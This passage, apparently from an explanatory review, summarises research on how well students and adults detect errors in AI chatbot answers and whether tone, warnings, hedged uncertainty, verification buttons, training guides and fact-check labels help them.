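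That is far above the 15 percent chance of reporting an error in the statistics lesson, but the tasks were very different. The engineering students had studied the subject, were asked about correctness, and were taking a survey about AI errors rather than trying to learn from the solutions. Only two solutions were wrong, so the result also depends heavily on how obvious their errors were.

Students were highly confident in most of their judgements, whether they were right or wrong. Students who used AI more frequently tended to do worse overall (a correlation of −0.36), and those who were more confident in their ability to detect AI errors may have done worse too (−0.30, not quite statistically significant). Deutsch and Oca interpret this as poorer detection of hallucinations. However, the score counted all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions, so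 frequent users may have been too suspicious.

An early study of physics students shows more clearly what happens when the subject is unfamiliar. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) showed 102 first- and second-year students three questions with four answers each. The researchers told the students that ChatGPT had written all the answers, but they had written one correct answer to each question themselves. The other answers, which ChatGPT wrote in January 2023, were all wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading.

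Most students had already seen the first question, about rolling motion, as an exercise. The second applied recent lessons about waves. On both, students rated the correct solution as the most scientifically accurate. The third question, which was new to most of them, asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of the bottom of a glass after someone stirs the water. (Friction slows the water near the bottom, so the higher pressure at the edge pushes it and the scraps inwards.) Students rated one of ChatGPT's flawed answers to this question as highly as the correct one.

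Students rated the language of the ChatGPT answers about as highly as that of the correct solutions, so the quality of the writing gave them little help in telling the two apart. The gap between their accuracy ratings for the two was larger among students who expected to do well on the question themselves. Those expectations can be wrong, and a normal ChatGPT user doesn't see a correct answer alongside three flawed ones.

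School pupils seem to do worse, at least when using an answer rather than marking it. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), high school pupils in Estonia solved mathematics puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the suggestions were wrong, and the pupils adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong ones. The thesis behind the study, *High school students' over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gives a sample of only 36, so the true rate could be quite different.

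For *Investigating Middle School Students' Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) watched 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 use the chatbot for science tasks. The pupils often failed to notice that an explanation was vague, and stopped asking questions early. A vague explanation may not be false, but a pupil who can't tell that something is missing is unlikely to find a subtle error.

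Students may not realise that they have learned less. KVIA describes an experiment in Turkey in which school students practised mathematics with or without AI and then took a test. Those who had used ChatGPT didn't think it had reduced their learning, although it had. ChatGPT's errors may not have caused the reduction, since students can also learn too little by copying correct answers.

### How much knowledge it takes to catch an error

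None of these studies measured how much a student has to know to detect a wrong explanation, but their results suggest that it is often close to what the student would need to answer the question alone. The physics students recognised the better answer to an exercise they had seen before, but not to a new problem. The medical students who followed misleading explanations came from the same population as a control group that scored no better than guessing.

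In the skin study, too, people who did worst without the AI deferred to it most, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu's explanation is that experts check the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while for a beginner the reasoning "may become part of the evidence". In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong suggestions didn't mislead the most experienced doctors. The least experienced doctors improved most with AI support, so the people who most need correct help may also be the most vulnerable to its errors.

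In the study of automatic marking, higher-performing students were less likely to notice when the AI had marked their wrong answers as right, and their learning suffered more. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that these students were more confident in their wrong answers.

Some errors take less knowledge to spot because an answer can be easier to check than to find. A student who can't solve 2(x + 3) = 10 can still test an answer of 3.5 by substituting it for x, getting 13 and seeing that the answer is wrong. A medical student has no such quick test for a diagnosis. This may partly explain why entirely wrong explanations misled the medical students but did not stop the mathematics learners from improving.

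People also need to use their own knowledge before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues found that people, even doctors, deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. In Steinbach and colleagues' trial, prior knowledge made learners better at recognising inaccurate feedback, but it didn't significantly change how much they learned from it.

### LearnLM in UK classrooms

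Pupils with an accurate tutor avoid most of this work. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it.

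| Outcome | LearnLM with supervision | Human tutor | Written hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second attempt | 93.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| At least one question right after the help | 95.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| First question of the next unit right | 66.2% | 60.7% | 56.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning because pupils answered a question on a new topic without help. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95 percent credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Its lead over written hints is much clearer. Google and Eedi have a commercial interest in the result, but random assignment makes the comparison more trustworthy than an ordinary company success story.

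The tutors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 messages with at most two characters changed. They later reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors, or about one in every 720 messages drafted. That review didn't cover messages they had sent unchanged, so the count excludes any errors they missed the first time. LearnLM's task was also easier than a general chatbot's, because it received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

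When tutors did intervene, they usually had other reasons. They made 44 percent of their edits to change the pace of a conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood, and 20 percent to adjust the tone. The trial doesn't show how pupils would have done without these changes.

The results also suggest that correct explanations may have done so little for Teng and colleagues' medical students because they read a fixed text, as the pupils with written hints did. LearnLM, by contrast, asked pupils how they had reached their answer and guided them towards finding the mistake themselves.

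## Warnings, expressed doubt and verification tools

The pupils who used LearnLM had human tutors to catch its errors. Someone using ChatGPT alone has only the answer and perhaps a standing reminder that it may be wrong. Researchers have tested whether a plainer tone, warnings, hedged wording, tools for checking an answer, and training make people more careful. Most of these studies tested adults online, so the results may not apply to students.

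### A fluent or friendly manner

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

People may have rated the two chatbots equally because fluency made up for the errors, or because they noticed neither the errors nor the difference in style. To measure the effect of tone alone, researchers have to vary it while keeping the content the same.

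Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, varied the chatbot's tone. They asked 477 participants to help test what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list and received wrong information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. Participants found the more conversational version more credible. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State, where Sundar works, reports that this held even for absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

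Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and lack human intuition and judgement. The conversational style made people less likely to think of the chatbot this way, and so more likely to trust it. McVerry doesn't say how much more credible the conversational answers seemed, so the effect could be small.

A chatbot's warmth seems to have a similar effect. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people who searched for information with a warm chatbot agreed with more of its incorrect answers. In schools, a chatbot's friendly tone may keep a discouraged pupil working, but it could also make the pupil more likely to accept its mistakes.

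### Tools for checking an answer

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a way to check the answer would reduce misplaced trust. They divided participants among four versions of the health assistant:

- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants could click to see whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which participants had to click before they could continue

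Combined with the two tones, this made eight groups of about 60 people each. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among participants who clicked a button to check. These participants were also less likely to accept the false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half of participants clicked.

The compulsory button gives better evidence that checking itself reduced trust. People who chose to click the optional button may have already been suspicious, and so would have trusted the chatbot less even without it. Everyone in the compulsory groups had to click, so suspicion couldn't affect who checked.

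A compulsory check may not work as well in daily use. Each participant asked one question, but a student might ask twenty in an evening. After a dozen checks that found nothing wrong, many students would probably click the button without reading what it showed.

Every participant received false information, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked as good as one that helped them tell true answers from false ones. Chen and Shu's catch rates have the same weakness.

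Yazan and colleagues' results are less encouraging about optional tools. People continued to rely on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked its answers, while others never did. An average can hide this difference. If half of a class checks every answer and the other half checks none, pupils check 50 percent of answers on average, but a better checking tool would not help those who never check.

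This may also explain part of the gap between what people say and what they do. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 75 percent of respondents said they checked AI output at least sometimes. In the Penn State experiment, where the button was readily available and the subject was health, nearly half checked. The two figures are compatible, since someone who checks sometimes may well skip a particular answer.

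In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. Students can easily ask a second chatbot, which could expose an error because different models tend to make different mistakes. But this is only a correlation, and people who ask a second chatbot may be more careful in other ways.

### What a general warning can do

The failure of the warning icon seems to conflict with an earlier experiment on 419 people. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested a warning about hallucinations on readers of three kinds of text: genuine content, content with a minor hallucination and content with a major one. Readers who saw the warning rated both kinds of hallucination as less accurate than the control group did, but their ratings of the genuine content did not change significantly. The readers who saw the warning also gave more "dislikes".

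The warning did what a good warning should do, without pointing to any particular text. It may have worked because many readers already had some basis for doubt. Someone who half-notices that a date looks odd may let it pass, but will mark it down after reading that language models make things up. If so, the warning helped readers use knowledge they already had. It couldn't give a beginner the knowledge needed to find the date odd.

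The two warnings also differed in form. The Penn State participants saw a small, easily overlooked icon next to a health answer, while *Fakes of Varying Shades* set out to make readers aware of the dangers of hallucination. The reminders that chatbots always display are more like the icon, and people who see the same line under every answer probably stop reading it.

### Shorter answers and constant doubt

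Li and colleagues had found that learners had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting a planted error. In a study presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, they tested two changes to the chatbot's answers. One version gave shorter answers, and another always expressed uncertainty. This study was also quasi-experimental, with learners in a science or mathematics subject.

Li and colleagues found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a statistics chatbot writes this:

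> If a coin is fair, ten tosses will often give five or six heads. These ten tosses gave six heads, so the coin is fair.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a slightly biased coin would also often give six heads. A learner can notice this without knowing statistics, but only by considering both sentences together. The gap is much easier to miss if three paragraphs on probability separate the sentences.

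Shortening an answer helps learners less when the error is factual. The wrong formula for the standard error looks as reasonable in one line as in ten. Learners have to look up the formula to catch the mistake, and shorter answers did not lead them to use other resources more.

Learners adopted fewer incorrect answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt need to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need another way to stay engaged with the material.

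The effects are mixed partly because expressing doubt about every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. The table compares two versions of a hypothetical chatbot that gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. One version hedges every answer, while the other hedges 7 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones.

| | Hedged answers | Wrong among the hedged | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
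| Doubt on every answer | 100 | 10 (10%) | No answers left |
| Selective doubt | 16 | 7 (44%) | 3 of 84 (4%) |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form:

odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds before × P(hedge if wrong) ÷ P(hedge if right)

If 10% of answers are wrong, a learner who knows this can put the odds that an answer is wrong at 1 to 9 before reading it. Expressing doubt about every answer leaves those odds unchanged and, as a detector, has an AUROC of 0.5. If doubt is instead expressed about 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, seeing it multiplies the odds by seven, to 7 to 9.

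Constant doubt can still change behaviour, as it did in Li and colleagues' study, because it lowers trust in every answer. Suppose a learner who can't tell right answers from wrong ones adopts 90 percent of what a chatbot says, and constant doubt reduces this to 70 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, the learner will adopt 10 fewer wrong answers and 190 fewer right ones. A learner who opens a textbook instead may learn more than before, but one who gives up on the topic loses 19 correct explanations for every error avoided.

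Doubting a chatbot's answers helps more when the learner has some knowledge, because the doubts then fall more heavily on wrong answers. It also helps more when the chatbot is often wrong. At an error rate of 50 percent, the learner in the example would reject one right answer for each wrong one avoided. As chatbots improve, a learner who keeps doubting them at the same rate will therefore reject more right answers and avoid fewer wrong ones.

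Expressing doubt selectively should work better than putting the same warning on every answer, provided that "I'm not sure" comes with answers the model is less likely to get right and plain statements with those it is more likely to get right. A study by cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues, described by UC Irvine (2025), found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. Adding phrases that expressed uncertainty helped users judge accuracy better.

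A chatbot could use measures such as semantic entropy to decide when to hedge, but it would then miss the same errors they miss. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the chatbot will state that answer without a hedge. A student who had learned that unhedged answers are usually right would have good reason to believe it, and might be less likely to check it than if the chatbot had never hedged at all.

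Experience with errors also leads people to adjust their trust selectively. In a qualitative study of 192 participants, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) found that encountering hallucinations did not make people distrust everything a model wrote. Their trust varied with the risk and the stakes, their earlier experience, their knowledge of the subject and their intuition about the answer. A student doing homework knows little about the subject and may think that little is at stake. People often describe their own habits generously in qualitative research, so these findings need some caution.

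### Whether a chatbot's help builds skill

Chatbots can also be used to check news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 adults in the United States and Britain for a month to test whether people who discuss doubtful news with a chatbot become better at judging news on their own.

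The participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they first judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated. The participants then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search Google and tried to persuade them of the right answer in up to nine rounds of conversation. Afterwards, they judged those items again, then judged new ones without help.

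The chatbot persuaded participants who had started with the wrong verdict to change it in 81 percent of conversations, and those who had started with the right one kept it in nearly 99 percent. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average between the first verdict and the second.

Participants' own skill did not improve. Before any help, they were 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, but this difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval from −15.3 to +1.7). On the new items that followed the conversations, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, a statistically significant drop.

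The later decline came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If participants had simply become more inclined to answer "real", their accuracy on real items would have risen.

It is less certain that the chatbot caused the decline. Every participant used it, so there is no comparison group that judged news for a month without one. People may have put in less effort by the third 40-minute session, particularly towards its end. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue and short-term dependence on the chatbot as possible causes. Scores from the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, and they show no improvement and no clear harm.

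The chatbot's advice was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items before the study and removed the six it got wrong. The participants therefore had little chance to learn when to resist it. When they were wrong, they gave way to the chatbot in four out of five conversations, so one that argued for a false verdict might have misled many of them.

Rani and colleagues then used a language model to sort the conversations by which of 21 strategies the chatbot had used, such as asking guiding questions or pointing out flaws in a picture. People whom the chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before receiving help (r = 0.46), while those who were given the answer at the start tended to be worse (r = −0.31). Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversations (r = −0.18).

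MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* suggests on this basis that chatbots should guide people's reasoning instead of handing them answers. The advice is sensible, but these correlations support it only weakly. The chatbot had each person's first verdict and adapted to it. If it tended to ask questions when people were already right and present facts when they were wrong, the same correlations would appear even if people learned nothing from the questions. Comparing so many strategies would also make a few correlations look significant by chance.

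### A guide to persuasion strategies

Training might prepare people for claims that nobody has checked yet. In October 2026, Guo, Ye and colleagues' *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* tested a short guide to the persuasive tactics used in misinformation. The guide draws on 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. GPT-4o labelled the tactics in each claim, and two researchers condensed the labels into 48 strategies in 13 groups.

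Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30 percent. Some strategies tended to occur together, especially conspiracy theories, fabricated information and fear. The guide described the 13 groups, how common each was and which tended to occur together.

The researchers recruited 749 US adults and assigned them at random to one of five conditions:

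- no briefing
- a prompt to consider whether claims are accurate
- a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false
- the guide alone
- the guide with the reminder, which the researchers call the full briefing

People who received the guide also practised spotting the strategies in three claims. All participants then rated how believable they found 20 claims about recent events, on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven claims were true, and the other 13 were false claims written by GPT-4o.

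The main outcome was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. If someone gives true claims an average of 5 and false ones an average of 3.5, the gap is 1.5 points. A person who becomes suspicious of everything will rate both kinds lower and leave the gap about the same, so this measure distinguishes better judgement from general suspicion, which the Penn State experiment could not do.

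The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not significant (p = 0.39). It widened the gap by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), but by only 0.04 points on familiar topics. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, so the guide did not make people cynical about them.

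The accuracy prompt widened the gap by only 0.12 points overall and 0.07 on unfamiliar topics, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. This fits the explanation for why a general warning may not help a beginner. A prompt to think about accuracy relies on what people already know, while the guide gives them something new to look for.

The reminder that persuasive wording isn't proof of falsehood also seems worth including. When Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the guide without this reminder, the model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its ratings of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower than it had without any briefing. The researchers did not detect the same problem in people, but they cite a reanalysis of earlier games that teach manipulation techniques, which found that players became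 more sceptical without getting better at telling true news from false.

The benefit for people is modest and uncertain. Participants rated their familiarity with each topic after the briefing, which could have influenced those ratings. Only 85 percent of those given the guide finished the experiment, compared with 92 percent of the others, so the guide readers who remained may have been more motivated. Even with the full briefing, people named one of the strategies in only 4.1 percent of their explanations for false claims, up from 1.3 percent. Nobody tested them again later, which matters given the MIT result.

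The guide is most likely to help students with posts and propaganda on subjects they don't know. Like the PCoT detector, it is little help with an ordinary ChatGPT error, such as the false sentence about oxygen, which isn't meant to persuade anyone.

### Showing people what a detector found

Unlike a general warning or a guide to persuasion, a detector can point to a particular claim. Highlighted words, confidence scores and checked claims could therefore help beginners most, but could also mislead them most, because a student who can't judge a claim also can't tell whether the detector is right about it.

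*Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023) points out that fact-checks by language models would help only if people used the information well. At the time, it seemed possible that these models would soon check nearly every claim on the internet. The title of the final version (DeVerna et al., *PNAS*, 2024) states that such fact-checks "can decrease headline discernment", meaning people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

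An invented example shows one way a fact-check could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Suppose readers believe 70 percent of true headlines and 30 percent of false ones. A fact-checker correctly marks most false headlines and rarely marks a true one as false, but it labels many true ones "unsure," which readers take as a warning. Belief in false headlines falls to 25 percent and belief in true ones to 55 percent, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 30.

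Today's models are much better fact-checkers than those of 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate their labels would be. It is still relevant to how people read the labels. A tool that labels claims "supported", "not supported" or "not enough evidence" can mislead readers who take "not enough evidence" to mean "false".

*HILL* (2024) presents an interface that shows possible hallucinations to users of ChatGPT-like systems. Nine everyday users first tried clickable mock-ups with various features, and links to sources and a numerical confidence score mattered most to them. The study then surveyed 17 people about a working version, and reports that it enabled users to question answers without overburdening them.

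A survey of 17 people can show whether an interface is understandable, but not whether users reject more wrong answers or how many correct ones they reject along with them. When tested on a standard set of questions, HILL did identify hallucinations in wrong answers, but that test didn't measure how readers respond to its warnings.

A brief search found no experiment that showed learners an automatic detector's output and measured how wrong flags and missed errors affected their trust. The closest evidence comes from the programming students who skimmed or skipped the model answer after an AI had marked their wrong answer as right. A tick beside a false claim in a chatbot's answer could have the same effect.

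Wrong flags could also harm learners, since even a good detector's flags are mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Students might look up the first few flagged details, find nothing wrong and ignore the rest, or they might cross out correct facts without looking them up. Researchers could find out which happens by randomly giving some learners a detector with realistic error rates and others no detector, then testing both groups on the subject a week later without the chatbot.
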